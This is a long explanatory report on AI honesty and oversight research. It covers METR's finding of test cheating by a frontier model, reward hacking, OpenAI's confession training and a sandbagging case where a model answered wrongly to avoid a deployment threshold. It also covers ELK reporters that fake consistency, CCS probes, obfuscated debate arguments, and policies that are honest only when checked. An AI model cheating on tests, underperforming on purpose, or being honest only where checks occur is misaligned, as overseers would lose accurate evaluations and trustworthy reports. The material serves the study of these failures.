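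METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In some tasks, the model's intermediate submissions concealed code that would reveal the hidden tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of the model's ability depends on how METR counts these cheating attempts.

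| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Counting an attempt that involved cheating as a failure gives the right estimate of honest ability only if the model would have failed without cheating, while counting it as a success assumes the model would have succeeded. Discarding these attempts avoids both assumptions, but it works only if the remaining attempts are representative, and here it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

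METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

On the long tasks that lost all their data, every attempt involved cheating. This might mean that the model cheats when honest work is unlikely to succeed, in which case better models would cheat less on the same tasks. Or it might cheat wherever it finds a weakness in the test, and long tasks may have more weaknesses. METR adds that the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

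### If the model later becomes able to succeed

A model that learned to fake answers may later get the tools, information or training it needs to find the correct ones. Whether it then stops faking depends on how it is rewarded and how often it still tries to answer correctly.

Suppose early training has made 99 percent of a model's answers to some kind of question convincing but wrong, and the other 1 percent are now correct. Only about 8 percent of groups of eight answers contain a correct one. If the rater approves all eight answers in such a group, every advantage is zero, and training does not favour the correct answer. With an answer key, a single correct answer among the eight would have an advantage of +0.875. The faking could therefore persist long after the model became able to answer correctly, unless the checks also improved.

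The experiments give only indirect evidence on this. The repaired version of the story experiment suggests that training can find correct answers when they are available. Because the model had the full passages from the start of RLHF, the result is not evidence that training can undo a habit of faking. Kirchner and colleagues' prover provides contrary evidence, since it could solve many of its problems but still shifted to wrong answers while it could fool the verifier.

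GPT-5 cheated much less on impossible tasks when it could flag the problem, which suggests that faking isn't always a fixed habit. But this result provides little evidence about solvable tasks, because the researchers couldn't identify cheating there in the same way.

A more direct test would use the story questions to train one model on shortened passages until its arguments became convincing, then continue its training with full passages and a reward model that could process them. Researchers could compare it with a model trained on full passages throughout, giving both the same amount of full-passage training. If the first model's accuracy caught up, its faking would have been a response to missing information. If it stayed behind, the earlier training would have made correct answers harder to learn even when the full passages were available.

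## When admitting a fault is easier than hiding it

A model that can't solve a programming problem may still be able to explain how it cheated. If its code passes only because it recognizes the test cases, the model can point to the lines that do this. In December 2025, OpenAI described a training method that relies on this difference. After answering, the model writes a report, called a confession, that is rewarded only for honesty. The confession grader also makes mistakes, so the method tests whether telling the truth can be the easier way to earn reward from a fallible judge.

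### A report with its own reward

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the procedure. The model first answers the user as usual. A system message, which comes from the developer and not the user, then asks for a report with three parts:

- every instruction, stated or implied, that the answer should have followed
- an assessment of whether it followed each one
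- any ambiguities or difficult judgement calls

A separate reward model scores the report for completeness and accuracy, and this score never changes the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a test keeps any reward it got for cheating and gets more for admitting it. The grader has no answer key listing the model's real violations.

OpenAI tried this on GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, with relatively little computation and data. According to the Center for AI Safety's ML Safety Newsletter, a quarter of the training was for confessions. In that quarter, the model still did the tasks, but its reward was for the confession.

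### Why an admission could earn more

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain the argument with a hard programming task. An honest solution passes the tests 10 percent of the time and cheating passes them 50 percent of the time, so training favours cheating. Suppose a false denial also fools the confession grader 50 percent of the time. If the grader accepts a true admission more often than that, training favours admitting the cheating.

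The two graders are equally easy to fool, but the model can tell the truth about its cheating even when it can't write a correct program. In the earlier example, all eight answers were wrong, so training had no correct answer to reinforce, but the model's reports on those answers could still all be true.

Let d be the chance that the grader finds a fault without help, and u the chance that it accepts a true admission. If an accepted report earns 1 point and a rejected one nothing, a denial earns 1 − d on average and an admission earns u. Admitting pays more when

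u > 1 − d

The table uses invented values of u, 0.95 for a fault that is simple to explain and 0.80 for a complicated one.

| Chance that the grader finds the fault | Denial earns | Admitting a simple fault earns | Admitting a complicated fault earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Barak and colleagues expect u to be high because a model that cheated on purpose can supply evidence of it. The grader then only has to confirm one fault, as it would if a critic had pointed it out. They also expect the most blatant cheating to be the easiest to prove.

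### When a denial earns more

OpenAI compares a true account with a made-up one that has to convince the grader. But a model doesn't need a cover story for a fault that the grader would never find. It can write "I followed every instruction", which takes almost no work and is also what an honest model reports after a run without faults. Lying takes more work only when the grader already suspects something or wants evidence for each claim. In the bottom row of the table, the denial therefore does better than even a simple admission.

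Developers could take extra points off when the grader catches an omission. If the chance of being caught were 1 percent, a penalty of more than 4 points would make admitting a simple fault worthwhile. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the penalty would have to be about 500 points, and a grader that sometimes sees faults where there are none would then take that many points off some honest reports.

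The argument also depends on how well the model can predict the grader. Suppose all the faults are simple to explain and the grader would find a fifth of them, but the model can't tell which fifth. Always denying earns 0.80 on average and always admitting earns 0.95. A model that knew which faults the grader would find could admit only those and earn 0.99. Such a model is the human simulator from the vault example, with the confession grader in place of the person watching the video. Confession training gives it no reason to mention the faults that matter most, the ones nobody else would notice. As models get better at predicting graders, convincing denials become easier to produce, and the advantage of honesty shrinks.

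The model must also not be penalised for admitting a fault. The ML Safety Newsletter warns that confessions may stop working if developers use them to train away bad behaviour, because this would favour models that hide their faults as well as models that have none. Rewarding the answer and the report separately avoids that direct incentive. But the same weights produce both, so a habit of misleading people in answers might still carry over to reports. Barak and colleagues see an advantage in the shared weights, because the model can draw on its internal computation from the answer when it writes the report.

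Finally, the grader has to reject false admissions. If it accepted every one, a model could earn full reward by always admitting a fault. The model might also admit a trivial fault to look candid and leave out a serious one.

### How often the model confessed

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks that were designed to provoke misbehaviour and differed from those it had trained on. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports 12 evaluations, covering instruction-following, jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's rules), factual accuracy and an impossible programming task that required a script to run in practically no time. In 11 of the 12, the model confessed at least half the time when it misbehaved.

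OpenAI estimates an average 4.4 percent chance, across its evaluations, that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess. That is a share of all runs, so the model didn't necessarily confess to 95.6 percent of its misbehaviour. At 4.4 percent, a model that misbehaved in half the runs of an evaluation would have hidden about 9 percent of its misbehaviour, while one that misbehaved in a tenth of them would have hidden 44 percent.

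The results for hallucination, in which a model makes up facts, are more detailed. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives these shares of runs across five evaluations.

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The four shares add up to only 95.3 percent, so the model admitted between 84 and 94 percent of its hallucinations, depending on what happened in the remaining runs. It also confessed to hallucinating in at least 19 percent of the runs in which it hadn't. OpenAI regards most errors in confessions as honest confusion, but anyone using confessions to detect hallucinations would have to investigate many false reports.

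### How much the training helped

The ML Safety Newsletter says that the trained model was much more likely to confess than the default. But its chart compares what the model admitted in its main answers with what it admitted in its confessions. Much of that difference could come simply from asking for a report.

Barak and colleagues compared the model's reports before and after a newer, somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, training changed little, because the untrained model's reports were already mostly correct. When it had misbehaved, the main change was that the trained model named an instruction it had broken, whereas the untrained model had said it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred.

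That is a useful improvement, but it may have come from more careful checking rather than less lying. OpenAI chose the evaluations to provoke bad behaviour in the answer, not a false report afterwards. Its researchers looked through the untrained model's failed confessions and found none that deliberately left out a fault. If the untrained model wasn't lying in its reports, these evaluations can't show that confession training would stop a model from lying.

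Results seemed to get worse on one evaluation, in which the model was told that a score above 50 percent would stop its deployment. This gave it a reason to fail questions deliberately. After training, the model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to avoid the threshold. Barak and colleagues call most of these cases borderline. The model accurately reported what it had done but left out the reason, which a developer would most need to know.

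### When the same weak grader scores both

Another OpenAI experiment comes closer to testing the argument. The model had to write texts in which sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. A weaker model that was bad at counting graded both the answers and the confessions.

The trained model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences that had some other number of words. This fooled the grader more and more often, so scores rose while the true success rate fell. Meanwhile, the model confessed to more of its failures, and by the end it admitted nearly every one. In one report, it wrote that it had labelled its sentences with the required counts but that the first didn't appear to have 12 words. Its reports were also mostly accurate when it had followed the instruction, so it wasn't simply confessing every time.

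So a grader that rewards false answers can still reward true reports about them, at least when the fault is easy to confirm. A security flaw spread over several files would be harder to explain and confirm. OpenAI also didn't repeat the experiment without rewarding confessions, so we can't tell how much the reports would have improved anyway as the model got more practice at the task.

A small independent replication used Qwen3-8B, an open model, on a similar counting task. The model's confessions became more honest over 100 training steps, while its answers kept the false labels in over 80 percent of cases. The confessions stayed honest when the prompt warned that failed answers would count against the model, but an explicit order to claim full compliance reduced honest confessions to about 3 percent of failures. This replication supports only part of the argument, because the confessions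 were graded by a program that counted the words correctly. The replication also encouraged the false labels by asking the model to state each sentence's length.

### Faults the model has not noticed

A model can't knowingly report a mistake it hasn't noticed. According to OpenAI, almost all missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realize it had made an error. In the replication, telling untrained models to number every word before reporting removed most of their false reports. Those models had failed to check, and more computation could fix that, but not a false belief that a model holds with confidence.

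Barak and colleagues also note that a model's confession might answer the developers' questions honestly but leave out problems they never thought to ask about. The researchers consider the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, more likely to reveal these problems. When they gave a monitoring model confessions in place of the chain of thought, it often did worse at detecting what had influenced an answer. Those tests looked for the influence of hints and biases, which a report on broken instructions isn't designed to cover. One advantage of confessions is that they worked even when the model answered without any written reasoning.

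Models can also confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B claimed to have four traits that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations or promoting itself, on 17.5 to 20 percent of the relevant questions. The rates for two newer Qwen models were at most 2.5 percent. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model that had learned from a harmless teacher gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession whose details depended largely on the question. A detailed confession is therefore weak evidence unless someone can check it against what the model did.

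### Other ways to get an honest report

OpenAI's method needs a grader for every confession. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, instead trained GPT-4.1 to imitate examples based on 385 school-level questions, each with one correct and one false answer. The model learned to give either answer and then say truthfully which it had given. The researchers then gave it tasks with an objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though these cost far more, and told it to keep that objective secret.

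The original model always denied having a secret objective. The trained model admitted it almost every time and made false admissions in at most 1 percent of cases. This is a large effect from a small amount of training on examples that contained no secrets. But the objective was written in the prompt, so the model only had to disclose an instruction, which it did whether or not it had followed it. The result may also depend on first training the model to give false answers. In an unpublished version that trained only the admissions, the benefit reportedly disappeared. The model already gave honest reports on such simple questions, so there was no dishonesty to correct.

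Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, studied five settings where models lied. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave wrong answers when the user seemed to intend harm, and in another, a model denied a hidden goal it had learned in training. General honesty training on unrelated examples raised the average honesty rate from 27 to 52 percent, and adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65 percent. Training a separate honest personality worked less well. This counts against the idea that confessions work because of a special channel for honest reports, although Wang and colleagues used much less training than a developer could.

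Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, had more success with a separate personality that reviews the model's answers. They trained it in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is off while the model answers and on during the review, so training the reviewer can't change the answers. Their test model, based on Llama-3.3-70B, had learned to exploit invented quirks of a reward model, such as higher scores for giving country populations in brackets, and to deny doing so. It never admitted this without the adapter, but with the adapter on, the reviewer flagged 96.6 percent of the affected answers and passed 95.3 percent of the clean ones.

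An ordinary Llama model with no information about the quirks flagged 46.1 percent of the affected answers, so visible oddities explain some of the reviewer's success. The rest suggests that the reviewer could use what the test model had learned, and some reviews named the particular quirk. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported the best of several review prompts, so the 96.6 percent figure may be somewhat too high.

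Models built to lie may also be poor stand-ins for models that come to lie through training on ratings. Cooney and colleagues found that many of these purpose-built models can't be shown to believe the opposite of what they say, so it is hard to interpret either success or failure at detecting their lies. Marks and Nanda (2026) address a related weakness by testing honesty methods on Qwen3 models, whose dishonesty wasn't created for an experiment. These models often make false statements about subjects censored in China but sometimes answer the same questions correctly.

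Developers can also penalize dishonesty directly, but this brings back the incentive to hide it. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that training against a lie detector reduced deception when the detector caught most lies, the KL penalty was strong, and the training used answers the model hadn't just produced. Under other conditions, the model could learn to evade the detector.

A penalty based on self-reports can also punish honest work. *HACKTRACE* (2026) used programming tasks with conflicting tests to compare such a penalty with one based on a detector trained on the model's behaviour. Both penalties kept cheating to about 1 percent late in training. But in one comparison, the self-report probe gave honest solutions that passed the tests an average suspicion score of 0.30, compared with 0.007 from the other detector. A score of 0.30 reduced a solution's reward by 0.6 points. OpenAI's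 method avoids this problem because a false confession doesn't change the reward for the answer.

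## Whether comparing many answers favours the truth

The graders described so far may compare two answers to the same question, but they don't compare answers to different questions. A model can therefore earn its reward by making each answer convincing by itself. A grader who compares answers to related questions can also look for contradictions. True answers all describe the same world, so they agree with one another at no extra cost, while a model has to keep invented answers in step. With n answers, the number of pairs that might clash is

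n(n − 1)/2

or 45 pairs for 10 answers and 4,950 for 100. Suppose a model invents each answer separately, and any two inventions have a 5 percent chance of contradicting each other. If the pairs are independent, ten answers are free of contradictions about 10 percent of the time, and twenty answers only about once in 17,000 attempts.

However, the number of pairs only measures how many checks a grader could make. The model may need to do far less to keep its answers consistent, because it can invent one false account of the world and answer every question from it. Its answers then agree with each other automatically, as true answers do.

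### False answers that agree with each other

Suppose a thief takes the diamond from the vault at ten in the morning and leaves the camera showing an old recording. The table gives possible answers from three models. The second invents each answer separately, and the third reports what a person watching the video would believe.

| Question | Honest model | Separate inventions | Viewer's beliefs |
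|---|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond in the vault at noon? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is the vault empty at noon? | Yes | No | No |
| Did anyone open the vault that morning? | Yes, at ten | No | No |
| Where was the diamond at eleven? | In a thief's bag | At the jeweller's | In the vault |
| What did the camera show at eleven? | The diamond | The diamond | The diamond |

The second model contradicts itself, because the diamond can't have reached the jeweller's and come back if nobody opened the vault. The third model never contradicts itself, because HumanAnswer, the formula given earlier for what an idealized viewer would conclude, draws every answer about a given video from the same set of probabilities. The chances that the diamond is in the vault and that it isn't therefore always add up to 100 percent, and asking more logically related questions won't reveal a contradiction.

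The honest answers may even look the least consistent. According to them, the diamond is in a bag, but the camera shows it in the vault. This makes sense only to someone who knows about the old recording.

Real people hold contradictory beliefs, so a grader could catch a model that copies them exactly. But the model could avoid contradictions by simulating a more careful person, and it would still miss the theft. To expose the error, the grader needs evidence from outside the story, such as a scale under the pedestal that the viewer didn't know about.

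A model could also describe any one possible world that fits the video. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviews 197 proposals for eliciting latent knowledge, uses such a model as a counterexample to several of them. Some proposals added consistency constraints to stop a model from making up answers wherever people are unsure, but these leave some details open, such as what happens on the dark side of the moon. Developers could avoid questions about the moon, but when tampering is plausible, the video also leaves open whether it took place.

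### Comparing answers about different events

A stronger check compares answers about many different videos. Christiano and colleagues note that the human simulator handles each input separately, so nothing keeps its answers consistent across inputs. Developers might find two cases with nearly identical actions, where the tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case would look suspicious.

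If developers choose the comparisons at random, the reporter can't predict which other inputs will matter, and there are far too many to prepare for. Answering honestly might then take the least computation, which would strengthen the case for penalizing computation.

Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result about a weak verifier who questions powerful provers. A single prover can work out the most convincing thing to say using memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Two provers who can't communicate must each give answers that fit with the other's without knowing what the other was asked, and in general they can't work out such answers even in exponential time. The verifier can therefore trust their answers on a much wider range of problems. Copies of a reporter that process different inputs are in a similar position, since they share a strategy but can't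 see each other's questions.

One of their examples shows how such a comparison could expose the human simulator. A robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops him. Over a range of possible plans, the vault has a 1 percent chance of stopping him and a 1 percent chance of altering the camera so that the diamond looks safe. Some of the plans repeatedly access the same location in memory. Because this can corrupt the camera, the predictor assigns these plans a 49 percent chance of tampering. People can see the repeated access but don't understand it, so they still put the chance at 1 percent.

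Under these plans, the diamond looks safe about half the time. Whenever it does, a viewer thinks tampering and a successful defence are equally likely explanations, and both together are very unlikely. Over all these plans, the two reporters therefore give these probabilities:

| | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
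| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | Under 1% | 6% |

In the simulator's answers, tampering and safety are negatively correlated, because a viewer who accepts one explanation for what they see no longer needs the other. Developers could penalize this correlation. Honest answers could show some of it too, since the vault might lack the resources for both, but the simulator's answers would always show more.

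This check works because the simulator combines two models that are inconsistent with each other, taking the video from the predictor and the explanation from the viewer. Its answers are coherent for any one video, but across many videos they include far more safe-looking diamonds than the viewer's beliefs can account for.

### Playing at being consistent

Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a reporter that learns to pass the checks. It could work roughly like this:

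1. Work out what a viewer would believe about the current video.
2. Look for a feature of the plan, such as the repeated memory access, that would make the simulator's answers show a suspicious correlation.
3. Adjust the answers to push the correlation the other way, without changing what they imply about the video.
4. Repeat this for enough features to avoid most of the penalty.

Such a reporter might look more consistent than an honest one, because people's beliefs contain systematic errors that honest answers will sometimes contradict.

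To choose which way to push in the second step, the reporter has to determine whether people expect too many safe-looking videos or too few. This could require running the predictor several times, but a smaller model might be enough to find people's mistakes. Suppose the predictor is a trillion times as large as the viewer's model of the world, and an intermediate model is only twice as large as the viewer's. If work is proportional to size, a million runs of the intermediate model take about 1/500,000 as much work as one run of the predictor. For a large enough predictor, cheating then takes less work than translating.

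Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. When people choose between several consistent stories, they usually also favour simple ones. But Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight" and think some check might still give the translator a large advantage in computation.

Christiano and colleagues were more excited about examining why a reporter's answers agree. For example, one neuron in the predictor might represent whether the diamond is in the room at minute 10, and another whether it is there at minute 11, with a strong connection between them. That connection would explain why a translator's answers about the two times usually match. A simulator's answers match because it searches for a story in which they do. Training could favour the first kind of explanation, but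 they had no precise definition of a "reason" for consistency.

### Contrast-consistent search

Researchers have also looked for consistency inside models. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which trains a probe without any labels. It turns each yes/no question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and one answering "No", and records the model's activations for both. It then subtracts the average activation of each group, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. The probe gives each statement a probability of being true, p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No", and training minimizes the average of

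(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term is small when at least one of the probabilities is close to zero, and it prevents the probe from assigning a probability of 50 percent to everything.

| p₊ | p₋ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
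| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

On ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time on average. The models' own answers, corrected for any bias towards one of the two options, were right 67.2 percent of the time, and a probe trained on correct labels was right 83.7 percent of the time. Probes trained on one dataset often worked on others, even when the kinds of question differed. The CCS loss is the same if the probe swaps true and false, so Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy of whichever reading did better.

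Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS applied to its activations stayed above 80 percent. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on UnifiedQA, which weakens this evidence, because the unfamiliar prompt may have confused the model without leading it to imitate the mistakes. They did not test CCS on a model that was actively lying.

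### What else satisfies the loss

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes/no feature of the questions can be consistent in the same way. Let h be 1 for questions with the feature and 0 for the rest. A probe that sets p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h has zero loss, because its two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0.

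The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe could represent it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS then did no better than chance at classifying the reviews, and many of its probes detected the added word perfectly.

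In a more realistic test, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and then gave her opinion of the review, which was chosen at random. The probes predicted her opinion instead of the correct classification. In a third test, the prompt never gave Alice's opinion on the final question, but earlier examples showed that she always answered wrongly about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted the answer she would give about a company.

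These results show that consistency across negation doesn't single out truth, though they don't prove that the probes read a representation of Alice's beliefs. Where her opinion was in the prompt, a probe might only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" matched one that had appeared before. A simpler method that ignores consistency and looks for the direction in which the activations vary most made predictions similar to those of CCS, so the consistency term may have contributed little to the original results.

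Burns argued in 2022 that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of these sets of beliefs may be consistent, and the raters' beliefs are another such set.

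Removing the more prominent features doesn't solve the problem either. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes removing them by grouping similar activations and normalizing each group separately, but notes that the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge.

### Labels that predict each other

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* uses a richer kind of consistency. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for a set of labels that score well on

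α · Σ log P(label | question, all the other labelled questions) − number of contradictions

where the model itself supplies the probabilities and α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high when the labels follow a concept that the model recognizes, so that it can guess each one from the rest. Labelling everything "true" would also make every label easy to guess. The second part prevents this, for example by not allowing two different answers to the same arithmetic problem to both be correct. The researchers then train the model on the labels it has found.

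On three tasks, this method worked as well as training on correct labels and better than training on crowdworkers' labels. One task was TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The method's success there is evidence that truth was more prominent than popular belief in the Llama 3 model tested, because the method should have labelled many misconceptions as true if popular belief had been the easiest concept for the model to recognize. The researchers also trained a general assistant this way. On average it matched one trained on professional human labels, scoring better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding.

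Canavan and colleagues tested how easily methods for finding the truth pick up other features instead. They gave a model two solutions to an arithmetic problem, one right and one wrong, and had a character in the prompt agree with one at random. This made methods without labels less accurate, along with probes trained on easier questions. In another test, most methods sorted statements from politicians and commentators by political leaning rather than factual accuracy, even when the model was asked about accuracy. In place of Internal Coherence Maximization, Canavan and colleagues used a method that needs less computation and was about as accurate in earlier work. The model had 8 billion parameters and answered without written reasoning, so a larger model might do better.

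*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory that helps to explain both sets of results. It treats debate, Internal Coherence Maximization and similar methods as searches for answers that fit together according to a pretrained model. It proves that, within a certain class of methods, using the pretrained model in this way gives the best guarantee on worst-case accuracy. But which answers count as coherent depends on the text the model was trained on. If that text contains a well-developed false belief, coherence alone gives no reason to reject it.

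### From checking consistency to training for it

A contradiction is still useful evidence of error, especially when nobody knows the correct answer. If a model puts the chance of an event at 30 percent by 2028 and 20 percent by 2030, at least one forecast is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr used checks like this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They found that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations of some equivalent positions, and that some of GPT-4's forecasts showed sporting records getting worse over time. Passing the checks proves much less, because a forecaster that gives every event and its opposite a 50 percent chance never contradicts itself on such pairs.

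Training a model to remove contradictions can make it more or less accurate, depending on which answers change. Suppose ten linked answers ought to agree, and seven follow the truth while three follow a misconception. The smallest change that makes them agree is to correct the three. If seven follow the misconception instead, the smallest change is to make the other three wrong too. Training for consistency may therefore make a mostly honest model more honest, but it may also lead a model that mostly tries to please raters to do so more consistently.

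One way to control the direction is to choose in advance which answer should stay fixed. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) fixes the answer that the model gives when the user has stated no opinion. It then adds a user's opinion to the prompt and trains the model to give the same answer. Another version trains the model's internal activations to match. Both versions reduced sycophancy, and neither requires human ratings of the answers.

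Training a model to give the same answer whatever opinion the prompt states removes the easiest way to please a rater, which is to repeat that opinion. It has no effect on mistakes that nearly all raters share, because the model may make those even when the prompt states no opinion. Developers also have to limit the training to opinions that come without evidence, because otherwise the model could learn to keep a wrong answer after a user has pointed out a real error.

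### Cross-examination and obfuscated arguments

Debate is another way to compare answers, since each debater can look for contradictions in what the other has said. In early experiments with human debaters, a dishonest debater could use a word in one sense and switch to another when challenged. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination as a remedy, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy hasn't seen the later exchanges, so it can't adjust its answer to fit them. If a debater first calls a machine "efficient" and later claims to have meant that it was cheap, not that it used little fuel, its opponent can ask the earlier copy which it meant.

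Cross-examining copies of a debater uses the same principle as questioning two provers separately. It works against a debater that has to hide what it meant, but not when neither debater knows where the mistake is, which Barnes and Christiano called the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater presents a long argument for a false conclusion, in which every step looks plausible but at least one is wrong. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the faulty step. Cross-examination doesn't expose it either, because every copy of the dishonest debater gives the same answer about each step.

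Suppose an argument has 100 steps, and each seems 99 percent likely to be right. If the steps are independent, the chance that every step is right is only 37 percent, but the honest debater can't point to a step that the judge should reject. If only one step is wrong, a judge who examines one step at random has a 1 percent chance of finding it. A judge who rejected all long arguments would also reject sound ones, including some that an honest debater needs.

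In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proposed a debate in which one side breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true. The second side can then express doubt about an argument without having to find its flaw. Their guarantee requires the honest side to have an argument that stays convincing when the estimates are slightly wrong. An argument that fails if any one of its hundred steps is wrong may not meet that condition, even if every step is correct.

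## Honest where checked, persuasive where not

Answer keys, debates and consistency checks all take effort, so developers can't apply them to every answer. A model that can predict which answers will be checked may learn to answer honestly in those cases and to please the rater in the rest.

### What the conditional policy gains and needs

Suppose raters check some answers and judge the rest by how they sound. Compared with an honest answer, a persuasive false one gains g in reward if nobody checks it and loses L if somebody does. If a share s of questions goes unchecked, always answering persuasively changes the average reward by

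s·g − (1 − s)·L

compared with always answering honestly. The conditional policy changes it by s·g, because it never loses L. As long as g and L aren't negative, it earns at least as much as either of the others. The table uses g = 0.2 and L = 1.

| Share of questions unchecked | Always honest | Always persuasive | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −0.88 | +0.02 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.40 | +0.10 |
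| 90% | 0 | +0.08 | +0.18 |

A perfect rater-pleasing policy would behave like the conditional policy, because the answer most likely to win approval on a checked question is the true one. But predicting how a rater who looks things up will respond requires predicting what the rater will find, so a policy that predicts only first impressions will fail on checked questions.

The conditional policy needs a signal that separates the two kinds of question, such as the subject, the presence of test files, or something the user has mentioned. The signal doesn't have to be perfect. If the policy answers persuasively on a share h of unchecked questions and a share f of checked ones, it beats constant honesty when

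h / f > (1 − s)·L / (s·g)

With the same g and L, h must be more than 5 times f if 50 percent of questions go unchecked, 45 times if 10 percent do, and 245 times if 2 percent do. So a rough signal is enough only when many questions go unchecked.

The network also has to store more. In the earlier invented example of a network that already contains both a human model and a representation of truth, the honest policy took 400 bits and the rater-pleasing one 500. A conditional policy needs both policies, plus a rule for choosing between them. If the rule takes 300 bits, the total is 1,200, or 800 more than honesty alone. If each unchecked question favours the conditional policy by a quarter of a bit, 3,200 of them offset the extra 800 bits. That takes 6,400 training questions if half go unchecked and 32,000 if a tenth do.

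### Random checks

Developers can remove the signal by choosing at random which answers to check. If they check a share q, a persuasive answer changes the expected reward by (1 − q)·g − q·L, so persuasion pays only when

q < g / (g + L)

With g = 0.2 and L = 1, the limit is about 17 percent. Raising L to 5 lowers it to about 4 percent.

This calculation assumes that every check finds the truth. If a check finds a fault only with probability d, the limit rises to g / (d·(g + L)). A rater who still approves 60 percent of convincing wrong answers after checking them has a d of 0.4, and would have to check about 42 percent of answers. If the same rater also wrongly rejects one honest answer in ten, with the same loss L, that rises to 53 percent. When d is below about 17 percent, persuasion is the better strategy even if the rater checks every answer.

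Selecting answers to check at random also doesn't help with questions that nobody can check. A model may recognise these questions by their subject, even if it can't predict which other answers developers will check. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) states this limit formally. If the supervisor lacks the resources to check an invented answer, that answer earns the same reward whether it is true or false. The paper concludes that no training on such a reward can make a model honest in both cases, even if the model can read documents that show which case applies. This conclusion seems too strong. The reward can't teach the difference, but if an honest answer earns as much as the invented one, inductive bias or habits learned on other questions could still lead to honesty.

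When developers know the correct answers but users would struggle to check them, they can instead raise the penalty for wrong answers. Pang, Ye and colleagues did this for models that answer questions about images (*More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, 2026). They collected 2,728 examples and separated errors that people readily noticed from "elusive" ones. Their training method penalises a wrong answer more heavily on questions where people are worse at verifying answers. Across three base models, accuracy on the questions with elusive errors was 5.8 to 9.7 percentage points higher than with training that rewarded accuracy alone.

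### When only one verdict can be checked

On some tasks, a rater can check some answers but not others. One failed test proves a program has a bug, but passing tests can't prove it has none. A model asked whether a program is correct can therefore avoid scrutiny by saying yes.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied rewards of this kind. On a buggy program, the verdict "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. The verdict "buggy" earns r, but only if the model also supplies an input on which the program fails. If the model finds such an input with probability p, honesty earns more on average when

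p·r / b > 1

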